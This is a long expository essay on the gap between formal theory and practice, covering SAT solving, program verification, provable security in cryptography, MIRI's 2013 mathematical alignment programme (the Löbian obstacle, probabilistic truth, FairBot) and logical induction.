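Suppose the solver first makes a true, then guesses values for 20 variables unrelated to these clauses, and then makes b true. The first clause now requires c to be true, and the second requires it to be false. If b is false instead, e must be both true and false. A simple solver would change its twentieth unrelated guess and reach the same two contradictions, and it might repeat this for all 1,048,576 combinations of the 20 variables.

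A solver that learns would combine the first two clauses into "not a or not b" after the first contradiction. It would jump straight back to the point where it had set only a, and make b false. From the second contradiction, it would learn that b must be true, so a must be false, without ever returning to the 20 unrelated guesses.

In *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023) trace this approach to GRASP and Chaff, two solvers from around 2000. On formulas for checking hardware and software, with tens of thousands of variables, the approach was up to a hundred times as fast as any other method. Researchers found that later progress came more from better algorithms than from faster computers. They tested this by running 20-year-old solvers on new hardware and new solvers on 20-year-old hardware.

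This is all consistent with NP-completeness, which does not imply that hard formulas are common in practice. But theorists can prove that today's solvers must fail on some formulas. Combining two clauses as above is called resolution, and a solver that finds a formula unsatisfiable has in effect built a resolution proof. One hard family of formulas states that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with no two sharing. This is obviously impossible, but every resolution proof of it has exponential length, so these solvers need exponential time. Vardi writes that such bounds don't bother practitioners.

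Theorists have found it much harder to explain why the solvers succeed. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reviews several failed attempts. Random formulas are hardest near a certain ratio of clauses to variables, but this ratio is little help in understanding industrial formulas. Some formulas are easy because a few variables control everything else, but industrial formulas often have no such small set. Many industrial formulas do split into clusters with few connections between the clusters, but *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proved that satisfiability stays NP-hard for formulas with this structure.

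Singh and colleagues suggest instead that solvers work through a formula in chunks and carry forward only a short summary of what they have learned. They proved that such formulas have resolution proofs of length at most about n × 3<sup>w+s</sup> × k × c, where n is the number of variables, k the number of chunks and c the number of clauses in a summary. The number w measures how tangled each chunk is, and s is how many clauses of the previous summary each new clause depends on. If w and s grow no faster than log n, and k and c no faster than n, this length is polynomial in n. They showed that the polynomial bound covers formulas for checking that a circuit gives the same result for x + y and y + x in floating-point arithmetic. But their result about solvers assumes an idealised solver that makes suitable choices, so it does not fully explain why real solvers find the proofs.

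Aaronson, in *Anti-Complexitism*, compares complaints about worst-case analysis with dismissing physics because it studies frictionless surfaces. He argues that theorists know the assumptions are unrealistic and that the theory supplies tools for making them more realistic. This is a fair defence of the theorems, but physicists can usually add friction and predict the result, and nobody has managed the equivalent for SAT after decades of trying. Vardi (2010) called complexity theory beautiful and asked for more of it, to explain why problems like SAT are often easy as well as why they can be hard. Savage and his colleagues had claimed more than the theory supports by treating a statement about the worst formulas as one about the formulas people want to solve.

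### Proving programs correct

McCarthy complained in 1962 that automata theory did not help anyone prove programs correct. Such proofs were already possible for small programs. McCarthy (1989) writes in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Turing and von Neumann each proved a small program correct in the 1940s, using a method that Robert Floyd generalized in 1967.

A simple program for adding the whole numbers from 1 to n starts with i = 0 and total = 0. While i is less than n, it adds 1 to i and then adds i to the total. To prove the program correct, one finds a statement that is true after every round, here total = i(i+1)/2. This is true at the start, when both sides are 0. If it is true before a round, the round changes i to i+1 and the total to i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2, so it is still true afterwards. The program stops when i = n, so the final total is n(n+1)/2, which is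 the sum of the numbers from 1 to n.

The proof is right, but the program can still give a wrong answer. The proof concerns ordinary whole numbers, which have no maximum, while many computers store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. When n is 65,536, the total should be 2,147,516,416, but a typical machine gives a negative number because the total is too large to store. Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls* contains a proof that a standard method for searching a sorted list is correct, but in 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that a version in the Java library failed on very long lists, because the sum of two positions could also exceed the maximum.

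In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that verification would never do for programming what proof does for mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, teach it, simplify it and use it elsewhere. A proof that a large program is correct is long and dull, so nobody would do any of this. Real programs change constantly, a small change can have large effects, and the specification of a large program is itself very complicated. De Millo and his colleagues also worried about overconfidence, citing a programming language whose designers had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program in it to be verified.

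Allan Pomerantz, a business computing manager in Philadelphia, wrote to *Communications of the ACM* that the article was the first he had enjoyed there since 1973. He had learned from it why he did not need to wait for proofs that his company's programs were correct. Leslie Lamport, who worked on proofs about concurrent programs, also wrote in. In a later account of his letter, he says the article made some excellent observations but offered a false choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect everything from it. He admits, though, that there were quite a few such enthusiasts.

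De Millo and his colleagues had argued that useful proofs would be too hard to produce and trust. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that even a perfect proof could not guarantee what happens when a program runs, because a running program is a physical process in a machine. One can prove things about an algorithm or an abstract machine, but only experience can show that a particular chip behaves like the abstract machine. Ten researchers in verification and software engineering published a letter attacking Fetzer's article (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), and he accused them of killing the messenger. In a later exchange, Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

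Fetzer was right about the logic, and the better verifiers already knew it. Avra Cohn, whose work Ardis and colleagues cited, had proved properties of a design for Viper, a microprocessor the British Ministry of Defence developed for safety-critical uses. She warned that one can't prove anything about a physical device or its designers' intentions, only about descriptions of them. A company that had licensed Viper later sued the ministry for claiming that the chip was proved correct, but went out of business before a court could decide.

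Verification has since achieved more than De Millo and his colleagues expected. In 1999 the National Research Council thought full verification too burdensome for routine programming, and reported that the tools could handle specifications of a few dozen pages at most. Ten years later a group in Sydney proved that the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the core of an operating system, meet their specification. The computer-checked proof took about 200,000 lines. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program requires. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with randomly generated programs. They found errors in CompCert only in the parts that the proof did not cover, while every other compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

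The errors that remain in verified software are mostly where Fetzer would expect them. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from wrong assumptions about the surrounding software and from mistakes in the specifications and the verification tools. None was in the communication protocols, which the proofs covered. Proof-checking software has largely resolved the objection that nobody would read the proofs, and AI models can now write hundreds of thousands of lines of checked proof, as they did for VP ≠ VNP. But a person still has to decide whether the specification describes what the users need.

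### Proofs of security

Cryptographers cannot yet prove outright that any public-key system is secure, because that would prove P ≠ NP. Instead, they use reductions to show that, as Condon and colleagues put it, breaking such a system would give an efficient algorithm for a problem "known" to be intractable. The quotation marks are in the original, and nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard.

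In a system that Michael Rabin published in 1979, the public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by N. Rabin proved that an attacker who can undo this can also factor N. For example, if N is 77 and we secretly choose 10, the square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. We give the attacker 23 and ask for a square root. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23 (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the attacker cannot know which one we chose, so half the time the answer will be 32 or 45. If it is 45, we subtract 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and we have factored N. So if factoring is hard, recovering random messages must be hard too.

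The same calculation lets a different kind of attacker break the system. Suppose a server decrypts whatever people send it and returns the result. The attacker chooses a number, squares it, sends the remainder and gets back a square root. After a few tries the attacker has factored N and can read every message. Rabin's theorem is still true, because it concerns attackers who have only the public key and an encrypted message.

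Cryptographers therefore defined a stronger kind of security, against attackers who can ask for decryptions of messages they choose. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed OAEP, a way to prepare messages for encryption, with a proof that it was secure in this sense. Several standards adopted it for RSA, the most widely used public-key system. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof. Other cryptographers soon repaired it for RSA, though not for every system the original proof was meant to cover.

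In 2004, Neal Koblitz, a number theorist and a founder of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes circulated *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which criticised this style of work. They thought the word "proof" suggested a certainty that cryptographers could not offer, and preferred "reductionist argument". They argued that a proof was a weaker guarantee than outsiders would assume if an error in an important one could go unnoticed for seven years.

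They also complained that many reductions are too loose to guarantee much security for keys of the size people use. One way to sign a message with RSA first scrambles it with a hash function, which turns any message into a number that looks random. The original security proof shows how to use a forger to break RSA, but the method has to guess which of the forger's hash calculations will matter. If the forger makes 2<sup>40</sup> of them, the guess is right about once in 2<sup>40</sup> attempts, so the method must run the forger about 2<sup>40</sup> times, which takes about 2<sup>80</sup> steps in total. Known methods could already break the 1,024-bit RSA keys then in common use in roughly that many steps. The theorem therefore rules out only forgers who take fewer than about 2<sup>40</sup> steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second gets through in 18 minutes. Nobody knew of a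 way to forge signatures that quickly, but the proof didn't rule it out. A longer key would restore the guarantee but make signatures slower.

Goldreich replied in an essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, accusing Koblitz and Menezes of misunderstanding the field, partly because they treated proofs in the "random oracle model" as typical of it. These proofs, including those for OAEP and the signature scheme, replace the hash function with a perfectly random one. In 1998 Goldreich, Ran Canetti and Shai Halevi had shown the danger of this by constructing schemes that are provably secure with a random function but insecure with any actual hash function. When Koblitz repeated his criticism in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2007, several theorists wrote to the editor.

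Defenders of provable security could also point out that a cryptographer found the error in OAEP by checking the proof, and that Bellare and Rogaway had themselves been measuring how loose reductions were since the 1990s. Security definitions force a designer to state which attacks a system should resist, while a designer who relies only on failed attempts to break it doesn't have to. These are strong reasons not to give up proofs, but Koblitz and Menezes were right that just calling a system "provably secure" hides the definition and the numbers that a user needs.

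Even a tight reduction with no random oracle covers only the attacks included in its definition of security. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed how to work out secret keys, including RSA keys, by timing a computer's calculations with them. Under the usual definitions, attackers could see a system's outputs but not how long it took to produce them. Some cryptographers have added timing to their definitions, but only after someone noticed that it mattered.

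## MIRI's decision in 2013 to pose alignment as mathematics

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, published very little mathematics in its first twelve years. From 2000 to 2004 it consisted only of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and it then put most of its effort into public outreach, including an annual conference. In early 2013 it took its present name, handed the conference to another organisation and decided to concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its term for AI that has humane values and keeps them while it improves itself.

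### Why mathematics

MIRI (2013) gave its reasons that April in the post *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. The post divided the open problems of Friendly AI into mathematical ones, which were already clear enough to work on, and philosophical ones, which nobody could yet state precisely. One philosophical problem was how to work out what people would want if they knew more. MIRI hoped to eventually turn all the philosophical problems into mathematical ones, as Claude Shannon had done for information and von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had done for rational choice.

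MIRI also argued in the post that mathematics attracts academic interest more easily than philosophy or research on AI strategy. Strategy research is interdisciplinary and speculative, and it depends on several assumptions that other researchers may reject. But any mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a precisely stated problem, and may want to work on it even if they don't think it is socially important. As evidence, MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and several other professional mathematicians had commented on the draft of a recent result within hours of its appearing on MIRI's blog.

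A comment is a much weaker sign of acceptance than a prize or the use of a result in someone else's proof, because it takes a few minutes and commits the writer to nothing. But it fits MIRI's narrower claim that mathematicians will look at a precisely stated problem wherever it comes from.

Academic standing was only one of MIRI's motives. MIRI found good strategy research hard to buy because very few people knew enough to do it. It thought it had a comparative advantage in the technical work, thanks to Yudkowsky. It could also leave outreach to groups at Oxford and Cambridge, which had more prestige.

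MIRI's leaders had different reasons. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) transcribes their October 2013 discussion with three critics. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, said that nobody else was going to make the technical progress, and that some strategic insights would come only from trying to design the systems. He also thought technical problems attracted extremely able people, whom he could then get to think about strategy. He listed academic traction after these reasons. Yudkowsky had very little interest in influencing other people. He wanted a community that would do the research, and he had never had much hope of handing the results to an unrelated AI project at the last minute. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

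MIRI later defended its approach without relying on reputation. It looked for problems that people could not solve even if the task were far simpler. Suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and only wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody would know how to write the program. The program would need a model of the world in which it could find carbon atoms, even after it learned that atoms have parts. MIRI argued that people have to know how to do such a thing in principle before they can design a practical version. In 1950, Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess, given enough time, but it took another 46 years to build Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion.

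MIRI also cited Turing and Church, who worked out a theory of computation before there were computers. But these precedents are all successes, so they can't show how often early foundations turn out to be useful. Even Turing's theory had little to do with practical computing thirty years later, in Forsythe's day.

### Löb's theorem and the trust problem

MIRI's standard example of a crisp problem was the "Löbian obstacle", which comes from Löb's theorem in logic. Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. Leon Henkin then asked about sentences that assert their own provability, as *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) recounts, and Martin Löb answered him in 1955 by proving the more general theorem.

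Let S be a consistent formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians write □A for "S proves A". They can code proofs as numbers, so □A is itself a statement about numbers, and S can reason about it. Löb's theorem is:

If S proves "if □A, then A", then S proves A.

Anyone who trusts S would accept "if S proves A, then A" for every A. According to the theorem, S can prove this only for the statements A that it can prove anyway.

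To prove the theorem, suppose S does prove "if □A, then A". Gödel's technique for self-reference supplies a sentence L that says "if S proves L, then A". S can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose S proves L.
2. Then S proves what L says, which is "if S proves L, then A".
3. S can also check its own proof of L, so it proves that it proves L.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, S proves A.
5. Since "if □A, then A", it follows that A is true.

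This shows that if S proves L, then A. L is that statement, so S has proved L. S can also prove that S proves L, and A follows.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where A is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that S never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that S is consistent. If S could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

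An AI system that acts only when it can prove in S that the action is safe might consider building a faster successor that follows the same rule, using the same S. The first system can infer that the successor will take only actions that S proves safe. To conclude that those actions are safe, it needs to prove "if S proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that S can already prove safe.

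Even if the first system can prove that opening a certain valve is dangerous, it can't prove in general that its successor will leave the valve shut. If S were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that opening the valve is safe, and S cannot prove its own consistency.

The first system could instead give its successor a weaker set of axioms, since a strong set of axioms can prove that a weaker one is sound. But the successor would have to do the same for its own successor, so each generation would trust less mathematics than the one before. Benja Fallenstein, one of the workshop researchers, found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent, according to the title of a technical report on MIRI's publications list. The chain of successors therefore need not end, though each would still have weaker axioms than the one before.

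The mathematician Nik Weaver took up the problem after attending part of a MIRI workshop in December 2013. His paper *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant reports that it has proved A, and the machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in the formal system S. But the machine can't conclude that A is true until it has fetched the proof and checked every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

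Letting the machine act on "S proves A" as well as on A avoids this case. But Weaver also considers a machine that has to establish that A(n) is true for every number n, and has proved only that S proves A(n) for every n. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had asked whether S could be designed so that it could always infer the first statement from the second, and Weaver showed that it can't. Let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof in S that 0 = 1". For each n, either n doesn't code such a proof, which S can confirm by a finite calculation, or it does, in which case S is inconsistent and proves everything. Either way S proves A(n), and S can prove that it does so for every n. If S could then infer that A(n) is true for every n, it would have proved its own consistency.

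Weaver avoided this problem by adding a new notion, "assertible", which means that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The tradeoff is that it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible", and it cannot assume that every statement is either assertible or not.

The difficulty arises only when agents require proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust*. The paper also sketches some basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. No one builds AI systems that act only on formal proofs, so a theorem about such systems is far from practice, however precise it is.

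### Probability in place of truth

The draft that Gowers commented on was "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. It concerns Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language expressive enough to refer to its own sentences can't contain a predicate "true" that works for all of them. With such a predicate, one could write a sentence G that means "G is not true", and G would be true exactly when it was not.

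Logicians usually handle paradoxical sentences by defining truth for one language in a second, richer language, or by leaving some sentences neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes the paper's objection that the second method also leaves a great many interesting sentences undefined. The paper proposes giving every sentence a probability instead, and letting sentences in the language refer to those probabilities.

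Let P be a function that assigns probabilities to sentences. P must be coherent, meaning that P(A) is the weighted share of possible interpretations of the language that make A true. The language also contains a symbol for P, so its sentences can be about P's own values. Ideally, P would be accurate about those values, so that for any fractions a and b, P(A) would lie between a and b exactly when P assigned probability 1 to the sentence "P(A) lies between a and b".

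This is impossible. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, then P assigns probability 1 to that statement, which is G itself, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is less than 1, so P(G) is less than 1.

The paper therefore keeps only one direction. Its reflection principle is:

If a < P(A) < b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(A) < b".

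In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the result, Yudkowsky uses the sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P(W) were below 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, so P(W) would be 1. If P(W) were above 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to that instead, so P(W) would be 0. P(W) must therefore be exactly 0.3. P then assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and does the same for any narrower range around 0.3. But P leaves uncertain which side of 0.3 the value is on, and assigns probability 0.3 to its being very slightly below. That is also the probability of W, so there is no contradiction.

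To prove that such a P exists, the paper matches each coherent function with the set of all coherent functions that describe its values correctly in this sense. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that at least one function belongs to its own set. John Nash used the same theorem in 1950 to show that games have equilibria. The theorem does not give a way to calculate the function.

The *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* reports the paper's conclusion that Tarski's paradox arises because complete certainty requires unlimited precision, and that allowing an infinitely small error avoids it. It also explains that P obeys the reflection principle, but that a contradiction would follow if P were certain of the principle as a general statement. Part of the trust problem therefore recurs when P reasons about the principle itself. Yudkowsky said at the time that the result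 did not resolve the Löbian obstacle, and that doing so would require a computable version and a demonstration with an actual self-modifying agent.

Christiano had brought the idea to a one-week workshop with the other three in November 2012. They spent the week proving that one version after another could not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that seemed to work. Yudkowsky thought they would have stopped at the impossibility results if they had not been trying to solve a problem about AI.

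The announcement attracted mathematicians. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, wrote about the draft twice. One reader who worked through it pointed out that the main theorem as stated was trivial, because it covered only sentences that do not mention P. The proof covered all sentences, including those that mention P, and the statement was only missing a prime mark. Another reader, who had never expected MIRI to produce anything scientifically noteworthy, was "positively impressed".

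### Two programs that cooperate

A second result used Löb's theorem to advantage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both defect for this reason, each gets 1 point, although each could have had 2 if both had cooperated.

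Game theorists had already studied what happens when the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program can cooperate if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither programmer can gain by switching to another program. Moshe Tennenholtz named this situation "program equilibrium" in 2004. But if someone adds even a comment to one copy, the two programs defect against each other.

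*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise.

As long as the axioms of arithmetic don't prove falsehoods, FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because no proof exists that such a program cooperates. For the same reason, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

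It is harder to see what two FairBots do against each other. Each one's move seems to depend on the other's, so one would expect both searches to fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports seeing dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try the question without a hint. All of them, like Critch, got it wrong at first.

In fact they cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". The proof takes four steps:

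1. From the programs' code, Peano arithmetic proves "if □A, then B" and "if □B, then A".
2. If there is a proof of "A and B", then there is a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. By steps 1 and 2, Peano arithmetic proves "if □(A and B), then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B".

Each FairBot's search therefore finds a proof, and both cooperate. By the same reasoning, two programs that each defect if they can prove the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, would both defect, so the outcome depends on which action a proof triggers. Vladimir Slepnev first proved the result about FairBots in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues developed it at MIRI's workshop in April 2013.

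FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though defecting would earn it 3 points instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, to collect the extra point. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

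PrudentBot's second proof requires the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only because no proof exists that the defector cooperates. Ruling out such a proof requires knowing that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself.

No program is best against every opponent, because for any program X, one can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". Real agents rarely get a perfectly reliable copy of each other's source code, and the proof searches might take impossibly long.

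Critch dealt with part of the second problem. The original FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, so nobody could run it. Critch's version looks only at proofs of up to k characters, so it is a real program that always stops. Löb's theorem does not cover proofs of limited length, so Critch proved a version that does, and showed that two such programs still cooperate when k is large enough, even if their code differs or they are written in different languages. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) builds on this work, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation again for systems of several AI agents.

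### The first year's results

Muehlhauser reviewed the new strategy in MIRI's *2013 in Review*. MIRI had held five workshops, four lasting one week and one lasting three, and 35 researchers had taken part. Fifteen had doctorates, nine in mathematics and four in computer science. Only three held faculty posts. Almost all the participants were under 30 and had few publications. MIRI had received 227 serious applications to attend and thought 60 of the applicants promising. The December workshop alone led to seven technical reports, and Muehlhauser expected to hire two of the year's participants.

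He judged that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all earlier years combined, which did not surprise him, since it had not tried to before. But he had hoped that more of the newcomers would go on to do independent work. Leading researchers most often complained to him that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or was so unclear that understanding it took more effort than they were willing to make. These complaints count against the traction argument, which was about how quickly a mathematician could understand a crisp problem, since many of MIRI's problems evidently weren't crisp yet.

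Muehlhauser also found that MIRI's problems were less unusual than they looked. He could find earlier academic work on every problem Yudkowsky had described, and many of the problems could be stated without mentioning AI. He concluded that people could work on the Löbian obstacle simply because they found it interesting as mathematics. But he also observed that the people who contributed most were thinking about Friendly AI, and that others could work all day on something very close to MIRI's concerns without producing anything useful to it.

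MIRI had chosen mathematics partly because mathematicians could work on its problems without sharing its concerns. After a year, its director thought that most of the useful contributors did share them, which is a serious difficulty for the strategy. McCarthy had made a similar complaint about automata theory in 1962.

MIRI nevertheless carried on, and its *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) says that the organisation had "tested and validated" its new focus and that it was time to expand. The plan cites MIRI's own research progress and reports that AI researchers had begun to ask what the technical agenda was and what their students could do. It doesn't cite any new interest from mathematicians. MIRI also acknowledged that newcomers found it difficult to contribute at workshops, so most of the next ones would be for people who had followed the research for a long time. It planned to find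 more recruits by writing an overview of its agenda, giving tutorials in several cities, and perhaps advertising in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*.

### What reached peer review

MIRI's publications list still describes two of the main papers of 2013 as drafts. One is the paper on probabilistic truth, and the other is Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's on the Löbian obstacle. Related work did get through peer review, mostly at conferences:

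| Line of work | Later peer-reviewed venues |
|---|---|
| Löbian obstacle | Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (2014); Interactive Theorem Proving (2015) |
| Program equilibrium | Workshop at the AAAI conference on AI (2014); *Journal of Symbolic Logic* (2019) |
| Reflective oracles | Conferences on logic and on artificial general intelligence (2015); Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (2016) |
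| Decision theory | *Journal of Philosophy* (2020) |

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's 2015 paper on the Löbian obstacle used a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews* believed the system was the first of its kind that could support reasoning about programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on to any depth.

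Reflective oracles are closely related to the probabilistic truth predicate. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle, and it answers at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. The bibliography dblp also lists the three conference papers on reflective oracles. The 2016 paper applied the idea to agents that have to learn about one another.

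The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* paper presents Critch's theorem about limited proofs, and the same journal had published Löb's original theorem 64 years earlier. The paper is the clearest case of what MIRI had hoped for in 2013, a question about AI agents that led to a theorem logicians would publish as logic. No paper on the list appeared in a general mathematics journal such as the *Annals of Mathematics*. Logical induction, MIRI's best-known later result, was presented at a conference on reasoning about knowledge in 2017. All the papers MIRI lists for 2024 and 2025 are about AI governance, evaluations or computing power.

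## Logical induction and the judgement of outside reviewers

Mathematicians are often confident of a statement long before anyone proves it. In 2016, for example, most number theorists believed the Riemann hypothesis and could list their reasons, although it had no accepted proof. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent such beliefs, because it treats anything that follows from the axioms as already certain. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for beliefs about unproved statements and proved that an algorithm can meet it. This is the best-known theorem from MIRI's programme.

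The difficulty arises even with a digit of pi. Let A be the statement "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If A is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies A. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so anyone who is sure that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be sure of A. If A is false, they must be equally sure that it is false. Either way, the laws rule out "about 10 percent", which is what a sensible person would say before looking up the digit.

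The usual argument for the laws of probability comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who showed that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can do this to you just by knowing a digit of pi that you don't. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the betting argument with a weaker requirement. Their reasoner may lose some money, but no bookmaker with limited computing time should be able to win an unlimited amount from it.

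### Beliefs as prices

Each day the reasoner publishes a list of prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30 percent. Meanwhile a theorem prover works through the possible proofs. By day n it might have found every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy gives the number of shares to buy or sell in each sentence, as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. The reasoner has to accept these trades at its own prices.

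Many of the trader's shares will be in sentences that nobody has settled yet. To value them on day n, consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems found so far. Each labelling gives the trader's cash and shares a total value. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such labellings, never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is:

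No polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

A reasoner that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

Suppose a reasoner's price for "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover reaches the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked $4.50 by then. After 1,000 days the trader has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and the profit keeps growing, so the trader exploits the market.

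A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither can be proved on its own. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling, so the trader doesn't need an opinion about which sentence is true.

Strategies have to vary continuously with the prices, because some sentences are about the prices themselves. One example is "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". At 40 cents it is true, so a trader should buy, and at 50 cents or more it is false, so a trader should sell. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price the reasoner could set. A continuous strategy has to pass through zero between buying and selling, so there is a price at which the trader does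 neither, and the reasoner can set that price. MIRI's 2013 paper on probabilistic truth avoided a similar paradox in much the same way, by allowing an infinitely small error.

### A distant digit of pi

To see what the criterion demands, we need a long list of sentences that are easy to write down but very hard to settle. Garrabrant and colleagues use digits of pi whose positions are given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and pi has no 7 at any of them. The fourth position is about 2 to the power 2 to the power 2<sup>65,536</sup>. Let the nth sentence be "the digit in the nth of these positions is a 7".

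Suppose that one in ten of these sentences is true, with no pattern that a trader could find, but the reasoner keeps pricing the nth sentence at about 15 cents on day n. A trader can sell one share, wait for the prover to settle that sentence, and then sell another. After 1,000 sales it has received about $150 and paid out about $100. It never has more than one unsettled share, so its possible losses stay limited while its winnings grow without limit. If the price were stuck at 5 cents, a trader could buy instead. The reasoner's price for the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach 10 cents as n grows. Once the prover works out a particular digit, the price of the sentence about that digit goes to $1 or to nothing.

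The theorem applies only if no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subset of the sentences in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Nobody has proved this about pi, though it would be astonishing if it were false. The trader may also have to wait an absurdly long time between sales, because the definition of exploitation sets no deadline.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

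The algorithm has to defeat every polynomial-time trader, and there are infinitely many. It first lists them by pairing every possible program with every possible polynomial time limit. A program that fails to produce a valid strategy within its limit makes no trade that day.

Next, the algorithm gives the traders budgets. It makes one copy of each trader that can lose at most $1, another that can lose at most $2, and so on, shrinking any order that might break the limit. It then combines all the copies into one trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 1/2<sup>k+b</sup>. The tenth trader's $5 copy, for example, has a weight of 1/32,768. With these weights, the combined trader can't lose more than $2. If any single trader could win without limit, the combined trader would too, because even a tiny fraction of an unlimited gain eventually exceeds the $2 that the other copies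 could lose.

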